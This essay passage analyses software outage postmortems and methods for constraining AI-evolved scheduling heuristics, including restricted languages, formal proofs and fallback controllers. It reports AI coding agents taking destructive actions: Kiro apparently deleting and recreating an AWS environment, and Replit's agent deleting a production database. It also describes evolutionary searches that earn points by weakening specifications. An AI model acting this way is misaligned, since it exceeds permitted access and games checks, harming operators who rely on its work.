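Operators often publish postmortems after serious outages, describing the causes, timeline and repairs. Postmortems are the best public evidence of how faults get past reviewers, tests and release stages. The best-known recent ones concern ordinary software, but operators would rely on the same checks for an evolved heuristic.

### Staged code, unstaged data

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of the Windows operating system, where a crash stops the whole computer. In 2024 the company released new versions of its program in stages, and customers could stay a version or two behind. But the program also read small content files describing new kinds of attack, and CrowdStrike sent each one to all customers at once to respond quickly. On July 19, 2024, one of these files crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

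According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, a type of detection rule added that February had 21 inputs, but the code that ran the rules supplied only 20. This caused no problems for months because every rule of that type accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never read it. The July file contained the first rule that checked the 21st input. The program tried to read the missing value, went past the end of the list in memory, and crashed.

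A test that compared the two numbers would have found this latent defect in February. CrowdStrike also had a program that checked content files before release, but it too was written for 21 inputs, so the file passed. This was a common-mode failure, because the check contained the same mistake it should have caught. Loading the file on a few test computers would have been a better check, because it didn't rely on an assumption about the number of inputs.

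CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others crashed every time they started, before they could download a correction. Someone had to start each of these in a special mode, often in person, and delete the file. About ten days later, 99% of the affected software was running again. CrowdStrike has since started releasing content files in stages and letting customers control when they receive them.

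Google Cloud's outage of June 12, 2025 also began when new data reached code that was already deployed. Google's Service Control system checks whether each request to the cloud is authorized and within the customer's quota. On May 29, engineers added code for a new kind of quota check and released it region by region. The code ran only if a quota policy used the new check, and no policy did during the rollout, so the staged release did not test it. Two weeks later, a policy with blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. The new code could not handle the blank fields, and Service Control crashed in every region.

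The code was already running everywhere, but it did have an emergency off switch. Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had used the switch everywhere within about 40. Google acknowledged that it should also have put the code behind a feature flag, which can start in the off position and let engineers turn the code on in one region at a time. Recovery was slowest in the largest region, where so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from. Random delays between restarts would have prevented this.

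On November 18, 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, sent out a bad file that its own software had generated. The file lists the features a program uses to tell human visitors from bots. It normally had about 60 entries, and the program set aside memory for 200. A change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate rows, which pushed the file over that limit. The program could not handle an oversized file, so it stopped, and the websites behind it returned errors.

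Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network. The database change was going out gradually, so some of the files were good and others were bad. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. The staged rollout of one component had made the fault in another harder to diagnose. Engineers eventually stopped the generator, replaced the bad file with an old one and restarted the program. Counting the entries before sending the file would have caught the problem, and the program would have avoided the outage if it had kept its last good file whenever a new one failed to load.

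Less than three weeks later, an emergency switch caused another Cloudflare outage. Engineers used it to turn off an internal testing tool, and the change took effect across the network within seconds. Nobody had ever used the switch on a rule of that type, and this triggered a years-old bug. The failure lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Operators should therefore test an off switch as carefully as the code it turns off.

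An evolved heuristic could easily have the same weakness. Suppose an operator releases the 40-line scoring function in stages but keeps its constant, 0.37, in a settings file so that engineers can adjust it quickly. If 0.9 scores better in a new search, the new value goes to every cluster through the settings file within seconds. Every cluster then places jobs differently even though the code is the same, so a new constant needs the same staged release as new code. Operators will often be tempted to skip those stages, because changing a numerical constant is the most common edit in the searches that Pelleriti and colleagues examined.

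New data can be as dangerous as new settings. If every job that reached the Borg function during its rollout had a memory request, the division by zero would stay hidden at every stage. A team that introduced jobs without memory requests everywhere a month later could trigger the fault in every cluster at once, much as Google's blank policy did.

AWS's outage of October 19 and 20, 2025 came from a race, a fault in which the outcome depends on which of two programs finishes first. AWS uses several copies of a program to update the DNS records, or internet addresses, of its database service DynamoDB. In the Virginia region, one copy fell far behind and installed an old set of addresses over a newer set. The copy that had installed the newer set then deleted the old one as out of date, which left the service with no addresses. The slow copy had checked that its addresses were newer than those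 in use, but too early. Tests with long artificial delays might have exposed the race. Engineers restored the addresses by hand in under three hours, but the system that starts new virtual machines did not recover fully until the next afternoon.

### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

On November 12, 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations, lost access to their mailboxes. The disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, from 16:20 UTC that day until 16:10 the next, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) describes a shorter interruption of nearly 18 hours for one organization.

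People connect safety alerts to email, even though it may not look like critical infrastructure. Okunytė (2026), in *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital*, reports that 15 guests were injured at a German theme park hotel after a Microsoft outage blocked chlorine alerts. An engineer at Microsoft could hardly have included that hotel when estimating what an outage would affect.

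The fault was a latent defect in a July update for the gateway servers, which receive users' connections and pass them to the right service. The defect involved a lock, which lets only one part of a program use some shared data at a time. Under heavy load, too many parts of an internal Windows process waited for the same lock, and the server ran out of processor time and memory. More processor cores made the problem worse, because more work could arrive at the lock at once.

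Microsoft had tested the update under load before releasing it, but the company admitted in its preliminary report of November 15 that these tests "tended to focus on weaker hardware with fewer cores" (quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix*, 2026). With this defect, the software could cope on a weak machine and still fail on a strong one, contrary to what engineers often assume.

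In its final report of November 20, Microsoft (2026) added that the defect existed only in a configuration that Exchange Online used, not in standard Windows. The many computers running standard Windows therefore provided no evidence about it. The best test would have run the newest gateway servers with Exchange Online's configuration, at the load they would face if other servers were out of service.

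The rollout didn't expose the defect either. According to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026), the update went to gateways worldwide and ran for more than three months without trouble. The final report gives three conditions that together triggered the failure: some servers were out of service, traffic from the chat and meeting service Teams had moved to the Exchange Online gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and says the gateways would have handled it if not for the defect.

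An example with invented loads shows how a defect can stay hidden until three ordinary events coincide. Suppose that each server normally carries 50 units of traffic and the defect stops it above 80. Peak hours add 20% to the traffic, and Teams adds another 20%. Losing 14% of the servers, roughly the share Microsoft reported, leaves the other 86% to carry all the traffic. The load on each server exceeds 80 only when all three happen together.

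| Conditions | Load on each working server |
|---|---|
| Peak hours only | 60 |
| Peak hours and Teams traffic | 72 |
| Peak hours and 14% of servers out | 70 |
| Teams traffic and 14% of servers out | 70 |
| All three | 84 |

A canary deployment in July would have run under loads of up to 60 and looked healthy. Any two of the conditions would also have been safe.

Once the first servers stopped responding, software sent their traffic to those still running. This works when a fault, such as a broken power supply, affects only one server. But the remaining gateways had the same defect, so the extra traffic stopped them too. In the example, if another 10% of the fleet fails, the load on each remaining server rises from 84 to 95, and each further failure raises it again. At the worst point, more than 80% of Microsoft's gateway servers were unresponsive.

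Limiting the traffic each server accepts could have contained the damage. If every server in the example rejected connections above 75 units, about one connection in ten would fail, but no server would reach 80. Operators should consider such limits for any evolved rule that distributes load, because a rule that does well in a simulator where the servers work may spread failures when servers are faulty.

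According to Constantin, Microsoft's preliminary report attributed the loss of nearly 14% of server capacity to an unrelated issue the day before, while the final report refers to planned maintenance. The difference matters to other operators because they can move planned maintenance, unlike an accident, away from busy periods.

Recovery was slow partly because engineers had to find a defect that was months old. Investigators usually look first at recent changes, and a tool like Microsoft's Gandalf, which gives those changes more weight, could lead them to suspect the wrong one. Waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed the servers that came back. Microsoft's automatic recovery software could restore individual servers but had not been designed for the failure of most of the fleet.

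Engineers could not simply return to the previous version either. Charles Lamanna, the executive who published a shorter version of the report, wrote that the company's normal rollback, staged releases and feature flags could not quickly undo a change made several months earlier. Going back to June's software could also have removed every repair made since.

Engineers instead wrote an update that restored only the faulty part to its old behavior. Developing and deploying it took roughly 15 hours, according to Slashdot. They took groups of servers offline, updated them and gradually returned them to use (Noureen, 2026, *Microsoft Explains Causes of Microsoft 365 Outage*). Each affected server needed one restart before it could accept the update and another to activate it. The need for the first restart would have been an obstacle for a feature flag too, since an unresponsive server may not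 respond to a flag.

Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive partly recovered earlier because they could move their traffic off the faulty gateways. But moving Teams onto the Exchange Online gateways had been one of the outage's triggers. According to 365Fanatic, Microsoft's planned improvements run into 2027, and some have no date.

### Waiting periods and recovery times

The table compares how long each defect stayed hidden with how long the repair took. "Stopped at the source" means engineers had withdrawn the bad file, turned off the faulty code or, for Microsoft, installed a repair.

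| Outage | Defect stayed hidden for | Stopped at the source after | Service largely restored after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Almost 5 months | 78 minutes | About 10 days |
| Google Cloud | 2 weeks | About 40 minutes | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Not stated | About 3 hours | About 3 hours for most traffic |
| Microsoft 365 | More than 3 months | About 15 hours of repair work | Almost 24 hours |

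Amazon typically waits 12 hours after deploying to its first region, which would have been too short for any defect with a known waiting time. Thirty days, the longest period that Gandalf watches, would have covered only Google's defect. Even then, a longer wait would not have limited the damage, because the bad policy reached every region within seconds. Google needed to send one region a policy that used the new code during the wait. Microsoft could have directed extra traffic at a few updated gateways while engineers watched. Waiting is useful mainly for triggers that engineers can't think of or can't reproduce.

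The last column shows why operators should measure the time it takes to restore service as well as the time it takes to reverse a change. CrowdStrike reversed its change faster than most operators could, but the computers that needed the correction could not receive it. Restoring a known good setting can also take time. In October 2025, engineers ended an Azure outage by returning to the "last known good" configuration in phases, but the disruption lasted more than eight hours, according to CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage*.

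Restoring a cluster scheduler's old function might take seconds, but clearing the jobs that queued up during the outage might take hours. Suppose jobs arrive at 900 an hour, the scheduler can place 1,000 an hour, and a bad rule stops all placements for two hours. The scheduler then has 1,800 jobs waiting but only 100 an hour of spare capacity, so it needs 18 hours to catch up. If it could place 1,500 jobs an hour, it would need three hours.

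### The dispute over Amazon

Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about whether AI has already caused outages at the company. The dispute concerns two groups of incidents, one at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025 and the other on its retail site in March 2026.

Four people familiar with the December incident told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to an AWS system. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. GeekWire quotes Amazon's reply that the cause was a "misconfigured role", meaning wrongly set access permissions, and that any tool or manual action could have had the same result. Amazon added that the incident affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it.

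These accounts conflict less than the tone of Amazon's reply suggests. Amazon's quoted statements dispute who was to blame and how serious the incident was, but not that Kiro made the change. An agent can choose a destructive action after a person has given it too much access, so the two explanations could both be true. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems, which is a sensible precaution on either account.

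The *Financial Times* also reported a second incident involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that the incident had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later confirmed to GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The March incidents had a larger effect. According to the *Financial Times*, Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in one week, including one that stopped customers from paying, seeing prices or opening their accounts for about six hours. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Proceed with caution’* that more than 22,000 users complained to a tracking site about an outage that month, which Amazon attributed at the time to "a software code deployment".

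*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts that the *Financial Times* saw two versions of a document Amazon had prepared for a meeting about the incidents. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but the reference was removed before the meeting. CNBC also obtained internal documents, in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for generative AI and planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site.

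Amazon replied on its website that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have.

Part of the disagreement may come from wording. An engineer who asks an AI tool for advice and then types a command has made an AI-assisted change without running any AI-written code. The time periods also differ, since Amazon's statement covers recent outages from one week and the deleted reference concerned a pattern over several months. Amazon could be right about that week even if AI-assisted changes had contributed to earlier incidents.

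According to the *Financial Times*, Treadwell wrote in an email that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing this requirement. Managers may have proposed the rule and then dropped it, or the newspaper may have misread the email. Nobody has published the full text.

The public record shows that the outages happened, that Kiro or another AI tool played some part in at least two incidents, and that some Amazon managers wrote about their concerns over AI-assisted changes. It does not show that AI-written code caused any of the outages. It also does not show that Amazon adopted the approval rule, so other operators should not cite the rule as established practice.

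### No public case of an evolved heuristic

No well-known outage has been traced publicly to a heuristic found by AI search. The Amazon incidents involved an agent that had too much access and a person who was given bad advice, which are different problems. Cases in which an AI agent deleted a company's production database, as Replit's coding agent did in July 2025, are also different, because a scoring function that only returns a number cannot issue a delete command the way an agent with permission can.

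The absence of known cases is weak evidence that evolved heuristics are safe. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of them had each run for a year with no outage publicly attributed to them. If the true cause of every outage became public, the formula for a clean test, 3/*T*, would give an upper limit of three outages per 100 heuristics a year. But if only one cause in ten became public, the limit would be 30. Nobody knows the real share, and neither limit would cover heuristics that waste capacity without causing outages.

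### What postmortems leave out

Operators write their own postmortems and have reasons to be careful about what they admit. Customers may claim refunds or sue, as Delta Air Lines did after the CrowdStrike outage. Microsoft and Amazon also sell AI coding tools, so they have a commercial interest in ruling out AI as a cause. Their denials may still be true, and employees who talk to reporters can have motives too. Amazon, for example, had announced 16,000 job cuts that January.

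Even a detailed report can be inconsistent. The summary of Microsoft's final report states that no mail was lost and that all queued messages arrived. Later in the report, Microsoft explains that some messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days expired and that the senders received failure notices. The summary is roughly right for organizations but omits this exception.

A postmortem can also make prevention look easier than it was. Google concluded that a feature flag would have let it catch the fault in staging. That is plausible only if someone had also tried a policy with blank fields there. With an ordinary policy, the flagged code might have passed in staging and then failed in every region anyway. Engineers can describe the right test once they know what went wrong, but before a release they have to choose among thousands of possible tests.

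Because postmortems cover only failures, they can't show how well a safeguard works. Suppose an operator releases 9,000 changes in stages, and nine cause outages. It releases another 1,000 all at once, and six cause outages. Someone who read the 15 postmortems would find that 60% of the outages followed a staged release and might decide that stages don't help. But the outage rate was 0.1% with stages and 0.6% without. Even those rates might mislead if engineers reserved immediate releases for small or urgent changes, but they would be much better evidence than the postmortems alone.

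Postmortems usually describe what the faulty code did but seldom who or what wrote it. For evolved heuristics, this is the most important omission. If an evolved constant made a scheduler fail, the operator could truthfully report "an incorrect weight in the placement function" and never mention the search that produced it. Readers would count the failure as an ordinary software fault.

Microsoft's report is unusual in mentioning AI. Microsoft wrote that the July change "was not caused by AI tooling," but did not specify whether engineers used AI tools to review the change or to write the load tests that missed the defect. Either use would be relevant to how well AI can check code.

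Operators could fill this gap with little effort by recording the origin of each change when they release it. For an evolved heuristic, the record would list the language model, the version of the evaluator, the recordings used in the search and the person who approved the result. Investigators could then compare the failure rates of evolved and handwritten rules in the same system, including failures too small for a public report. If operators looked for this information only after an outage, the search logs might be gone, and nobody might remember which of several similar rules had come from a search.

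## Restricted languages, proofs and runtime fallbacks

A record of a heuristic's origin helps investigators after a failure but does not limit the harm. Engineers can limit it in advance, even if nobody has read the code closely, by restricting the code the search can produce, proving that the finished code has certain properties, or keeping a simpler rule ready to take over while the new one runs.

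### Letting the search write only the decision

Dwivedula and colleagues built Vulcan after finding memory bugs and misreported metadata in freely written caching rules. Engineers using Vulcan write the code that collects measurements, determines when the heuristic runs and carries out its decisions. The language model writes only a small function in the middle, which takes one of two forms.

A VALUE function turns measurements into a single number, such as how many copies of a service to run. A RANK function gives each candidate a score, and trusted code sorts the candidates and acts on the result. Choosing which items to drop from a cache is a ranking problem, and so is choosing which machine in a cluster should run a job. In the cluster scheduler, the evolved function would score the machines, while trusted code would exclude those without room and place the job.

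Neither kind of function can store data between calls, but good heuristics often need some history, such as the number of jobs that started on a machine in the past minute. Vulcan provides this through listeners, trusted components that maintain running averages, counts and percentiles. The language model chooses which listeners to attach to which measurements. In one experiment, an evolved scheduler saved 2.6 times as much money with listeners as without them.

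The model has to write its function in Anvil, a small language based on C++. Anvil has numbers, arithmetic, if-statements and loops with a fixed limit. It has no arrays, pointers (variables that hold memory addresses), recursion (functions that call themselves) or heap allocation (requesting extra memory as the program runs). Anvil's compiler rejects any program that breaks these rules and translates the rest into C in under a second.

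These omissions are enough to show that every Anvil function ends. A simple statement takes one step, and an if-statement takes no longer than its test and its longer branch together. If each pass through a loop takes at most *b* steps and the loop makes at most *n* passes, the loop takes roughly *nb* steps at most. No function can call itself, so no chain of calls can go on forever. Every program is a finite combination of these parts, so its running time has a limit. For example, one evolved scheduler loops over 18 past observations, so if each pass takes at most ten steps, the loop finishes within about 180.

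Anvil's restrictions also make its programs memory-safe. Each variable holds one number in a memory location that the compiler chooses, and a program cannot refer to any other location. It cannot read past the end of a list, because Anvil has no lists. Anvil also has no command for requesting or releasing memory, so a program cannot leak memory or release the same memory twice, which rules out the double-free bug from the caching experiments.

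However, the guarantees depend on the trusted code. Anvil functions use listeners written in C++, and a memory bug in a listener would affect every heuristic that used it. A guarantee that a function ends is also much weaker than a time limit. Three nested loops of a million passes each would take 10¹⁸ steps, or about 32 years at a billion steps a second, so engineers still need a separate limit on running time. The guarantees also do not cover arithmetic. The Borg scoring function uses nothing that Anvil forbids, but it would divide by zero for a job that requests no memory.

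### What the restrictions cost

A restricted language could rule out the best heuristics, as the group's earlier and much narrower design seems to have done. Vulcan mostly avoided this. In the first test, the heuristic decided when to run a job with a deadline on cheap but interruptible spot instances. Over 21,600 simulated jobs, the evolved rule saved an average of $7.12 a job compared with a simple greedy rule. That was 4.9 times the saving from the best published handwritten rule and 1.7 times the saving from an unrestricted search with the same budget.

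The handwritten rule cost more than the greedy rule in 52% of cases because it moves to full-price machines whenever a job falls behind schedule, even if spot instances have been plentiful. The evolved rule checks recent spot availability before moving.

In a harder version, where jobs could also move between regions, Vulcan saved about 7% less than the unrestricted search. Vulcan's design may explain part of that gap. One function decides whether to move and a second decides where, so the availability of an especially good region cannot prompt a move. But Dwivedula and colleagues describe only one search of each kind for each version of the problem, so luck could account for some of the difference in either direction.

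The caching results were more modest. Across 32 combinations of workload, cache size and item size, the evolved rules beat all nine existing rules in two and ranked in the top three in 13. In one combination, the evolved rule missed 35.4% of requests, while SIEVE, a strong general rule, missed 73.4%. But at least one existing rule did as well or better in 30 of the 32 combinations, so an operator with time to test all nine might often gain nothing from a search. However, one of the strongest existing rules takes 27 times as long to run as the evolved rules.

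The third test was the memory experiment on real hardware. The evolved rule that beat a strong handwritten one there scores each page (block of data), and the pages with the highest scores move into the computer's fastest memory. The rule uses two averages of how often a program uses each page, *f*, which follows recent changes closely, and *s*, which follows them slowly. The score is

*f* × (1 + 0.55 × the smaller of *f*/*s* and 2.5)

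A page with *f* = 100 and *s* = 100 scores 155, while one with *f* = 100 and *s* = 50 scores 210 because its use is growing. A reviewer can understand the rule in a minute, although the 0.55 is unexplained, like the constants in other evolved rules.

### How Linux checks programs that use pointers

Linux has a less restrictive system called eBPF, which lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system. These programs may use pointers, so before a program runs, a kernel component called the verifier checks each use. It follows the paths the program could take and tracks the range of values each variable could hold. If a program reads item *i* of a ten-item list, the verifier accepts the program only if earlier code ensures that *i* is between 0 and 9. It also rejects programs it cannot show will end.

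Programmers can express more in eBPF than in Anvil, but they have to trust a much more complicated checker, the eBPF verifier. Researchers have found bugs in the verifier that let unsafe programs through. It also rejects some safe programs because it cannot prove them safe. Dwivedula and colleagues add that eBPF, unlike Anvil, does not rule out memory leaks.

Since version 6.12, released in November 2024, Linux has included sched_ext, which lets an eBPF program choose which task runs next on each processor. The verifier cannot establish that these choices are fair, so a scheduler could pass every check and still leave a task waiting forever.

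The kernel therefore monitors the scheduler as it runs. If a task that is ready to run waits longer than a set limit (at most 30 seconds), the kernel removes the eBPF scheduler and returns every task to the default one. It does the same after an internal error or when an administrator presses a key combination. This makes sched_ext a comparatively safe place to try an evolved scheduler. But with a 30-second limit, a scheduler that keeps a task waiting for 29 seconds every time would never trigger the switch, even though the computer would be almost unusable.

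### Proofs for 123 libraries

A restricted language gives every program the same few guarantees. Formal verification can establish other guarantees, including for programs that manage their own memory. An engineer or an AI model writes a mathematical proof that the code has a stated property, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step.

Formal verification used to be too expensive for most software. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. Its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026) completed a proof that, under a published list of assumptions, seL4 on 64-bit ARM chips stops applications from learning information without permission.

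AI has greatly reduced the human work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, reports that the proofs total 180 million lines, an average of almost 1.5 million per library. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

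EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees apply only to 239 small test programs, which engineers normally use to feed random data to the libraries. For any input under 64 MB, each test program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Random testing could not establish this, because there are far too many possible inputs to try.

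But the proofs do not cover library functions that the test programs never call. A proof about the tests in the caching experiments, for example, would have missed the double-free bug, as the tests did.

The proofs also assume a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V chips, while most data centers use x86 or ARM chips. Other groups have begun to verify code on those chips. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering the complete run of one Linux program on x86. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs of security properties of the Signal messaging protocol's code on ARM.

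The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years is also uneven, because the seL4 proof establishes that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires, while the proofs for the 123 libraries mainly rule out crashes and memory errors. An image library that output the wrong image could still pass.

### Two properties of a scheduler

Some properties of a cluster scheduler are easy to state exactly. One is that it never places a job on a machine without room:

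for every job *j* and machine *M*, if the scheduler places *j* on *M*, then *j* needs no more CPUs and no more memory than *M* has free

The proof is short if trusted code first lists the machines with enough room and then chooses only from that list. The evolved function's scores can reorder the list but cannot add a machine to it. The property therefore holds whatever the function returns, as long as the function finishes and cannot alter the list. The trusted code must also leave the job waiting if the list is empty or the scores are not valid numbers.

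This proof holds for any scoring formula, so it remains valid when next week's search replaces the function. It requires accurate records of free CPUs and memory. If two schedulers read the same record at the same moment, both may allocate the last 8 GB.

The scheduler should also never starve a low-priority job, meaning leave it waiting indefinitely. The specification "every job eventually starts" is impossible to meet if urgent jobs keep arriving faster than the cluster can run them, and it would also allow a job to wait a year.

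Engineers could add a deadline and an assumption about demand, but a cap on total demand would not guarantee that a low-priority job starts within, say, four hours. Suppose a cluster has 50 machines with 20 CPUs each, and urgent jobs never use more than 90% of the 1,000 CPUs. If the scheduler spreads urgent jobs using that 90% evenly, each machine has only two free CPUs, and a low-priority job that needs four can wait forever while 100 CPUs stand idle. The assumption would have to describe how free CPUs are distributed, which depends on the evolved function's own choices. It would also have to hold in practice. After a power failure, urgent jobs might need the whole cluster, and the proof would no longer apply.

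Engineers can get a provable guarantee by changing the scheduler. Once a job has waited four hours, trusted code could reserve a machine for it and place nothing else there. If no job may run longer than 24 hours and the reserved machine keeps working, the waiting job will start within 28 hours. But if 50 jobs reached the four-hour limit together, their reservations would take up the entire cluster. To prevent this, engineers would need to cap the number of reserved machines and accept a longer guaranteed wait. They would have to judge whether that tradeoff is worthwhile, since it can't be settled by proof.

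Machine-written rules for steel rolling show the difference between these two kinds of property. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write rules for pressing a hot slab to a target thickness over several passes. Automated proofs established key safety properties for all 174 rules, but the rule with the best score stalled under operating conditions outside those used in the search. Neither the score nor the proven properties revealed this, because none of them required the rule to keep making progress.

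The proofs also covered the rule's commands but not their physical effects. In 81 test cases, the best evolved rule exceeded the limits on force or torque 13 times, compared with four times for a simple handwritten rule. An operator who knew only that all 174 rules had passed the safety checks would not expect that result.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker confirms that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that it proves something useful. In *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 1,640 solutions to simple programming problems in a language that supports proofs. The verifier accepted 99.1% of them. Of those, 94.7% contained no statement about what the program's result should be, and only 1.9% had one that referred to the separate specification. The model was following an example that lacked such a statement,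 so the low figure doesn't measure its ability. But a report of "99.1% verified" would still badly mislead an operator.

The group's own system requires every proof to refer to the specification. Even then, 11% to 15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests on two sets of problems. This can happen when a specification is too weak. For example, if a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only a result of zero or more, a program that always returns 0 will pass verification.

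An assumption can also be impossible to satisfy. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI system that had to translate a false algebraic statement into formal language. The statement was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the correct answer is 45. The system added the condition that *x* is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. A proof about starvation could go wrong in the same way if it assumed a level of demand that the cluster never has.

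The danger grows when a search can change the specification. *AutoICE* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used evolutionary search to write C programs together with their specifications. Each candidate earned one point if its syntax was valid and another if a tool proved that the code met its specification. The best version verified 90.36% of the test problems. But a candidate could earn the second point as easily by weakening the specification as by improving the code, much as other evolved programs have gained points by removing a constraint. The specification, like any other check, should therefore be kept outside the code the search can edit.

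Proofs also depend on software that nobody has proved correct. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts an attempt to break a compression program that had machine-checked proofs. An AI agent ran the program almost 106 million times on deliberately awkward files. It found no memory errors in the program's own code, which is impressive for software of this kind. But it found a memory bug in the Lean runtime and a crash in the program's archive reader, for which nobody had written proofs. Each fault could be triggered by a 156-byte file that declared a false size.

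### A trusted rule in reserve

If engineers cannot prove that a heuristic will behave well, they can monitor it and replace it if it behaves badly. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is a standard design for this. An untrusted controller normally runs the system, and a simpler, usually less efficient trusted controller serves as the backup. A monitor measures the system's state, and a switching condition specifies when the trusted controller takes over. Engineers then need strong evidence only for the trusted controller, the monitor and the switch.

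For the cluster scheduler, the untrusted controller is the evolved rule, and the trusted one could be the old handwritten rule. Suppose the operator wants no job to wait longer than 30 minutes. A natural choice is to switch to the old rule once any job has waited a certain time, but that time must be well below 30 minutes because the old rule starts from whatever state the new rule has left.

Suppose the evolved rule has put a few small jobs on every machine, and the longest-waiting job needs a whole machine to itself. After the switch, the old rule must set one machine aside and let its jobs finish, which can take 20 minutes. The monitor and the switch together may take another two. If *L* is the limit, *d* the delay in switching and *R* the longest recovery time, the switch must begin when a job has waited no longer than

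*L* − *d* − *R* = 30 − 2 − 20 = 8 minutes

If engineers set the threshold at 25 minutes, the job could wait 47 minutes (25 + 2 + 20) and exceed the limit, even though the threshold is below it. This could happen even if the monitor, the switch and the old rule all worked as designed.

Setting the threshold too low can also lose much of the evolved rule's benefit. If some jobs wait ten minutes on any busy morning, a threshold of eight minutes will turn off the rule every day. Engineers could instead monitor the cause of the delay, such as how many machines the scheduler could empty within 20 minutes. That number would fall before any job had waited long.

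An untested fallback can fail even if the system switches to it in time. Suppose engineers last measured the old rule on 1,000 machines with 50 jobs waiting. It scored every job on every machine, or 50,000 scores, in one second. The cluster now has 10,000 machines, and a power failure leaves 5,000 jobs waiting. The rule has to calculate 50 million scores, which takes about 17 minutes at the same speed. If this adds 17 minutes to the recovery, a job could again wait 47 minutes despite the correct threshold. Operators should therefore test the fallback under the conditions in which it would take over.

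The parts can also share a fault. If the monitor gets its queue times from the scheduler and the evolved rule freezes the scheduler, the monitor may keep reading the last healthy value. A monitor should measure waiting times independently of the scheduler and treat missing data as a reason to switch to the fallback rule. If the records of free memory are wrong, both rules will make bad placements.

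Simplex works best when the trusted controller can always keep the system within its limits. Engineers can often calculate whether it can for a machine whose physics they understand, but a scheduler cannot control how many jobs arrive. If demand exceeds the cluster's capacity, no rule can keep the wait below 30 minutes. The monitor would then turn off the evolved rule because of a delay the rule did not cause, and might replace it with a less efficient one when the cluster is busiest.

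Finally, the monitor reacts only to the quantity engineers chose to measure. A rule that gradually strands more memory may cause no long waits until the cluster is almost full. Comparison with a group of clusters that keeps using the old rule is a better way to detect that kind of harm.

### What people still have to judge

A safe program can still make bad decisions, and a proof covers only what somebody specified. An evolved scoring function with a misplaced minus sign, for example, would always rank the worst machine first. It could still be a valid Anvil program, and the proof that no job goes to a machine without room would still hold. Under light load, jobs might start quickly enough not to trigger the monitor either. Vulcan's memory search began with a function that met every guarantee Anvil offers but was useless, because it scored every page as zero and so never moved any data.

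Supporters can reply that these methods leave people with much less to judge. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it, since a proof checker rejects an invalid proof however convincing it looks. In the work on Signal, Chaudhuri and colleagues report 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof resting on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read the trusted lines in 130 hours, while reading all the proofs would take about 16 years of full-time work.

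Vulcan offers a similar saving. Its library and the Anvil compiler have about 3,500 lines each, or about 35 hours of reading in total, and every later heuristic can reuse them. Engineers also write 62 to 104 lines for each type of task, and one 74-line template was enough for all 32 caching searches. Reviewers of a new heuristic need not check for memory errors or hidden changes to the rest of the system, so they can spend their time on the formula and the workloads used to select it.

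This is a strong argument, especially for an operator who replaces heuristics every week, but the remaining lines are harder to judge than ordinary code. Tolmach and Klaus think that choosing the right specification and model has become the bottleneck as proofs have become easier to produce. They work for a company that sells formal verification and benefits if customers agree, but the weak specifications that Vempaty and colleagues describe support their view. A mistake in a trusted line can also undermine every proof that relies on it, so people should probably read those lines more slowly than 200 an hour.

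## What safety-critical software standards would require

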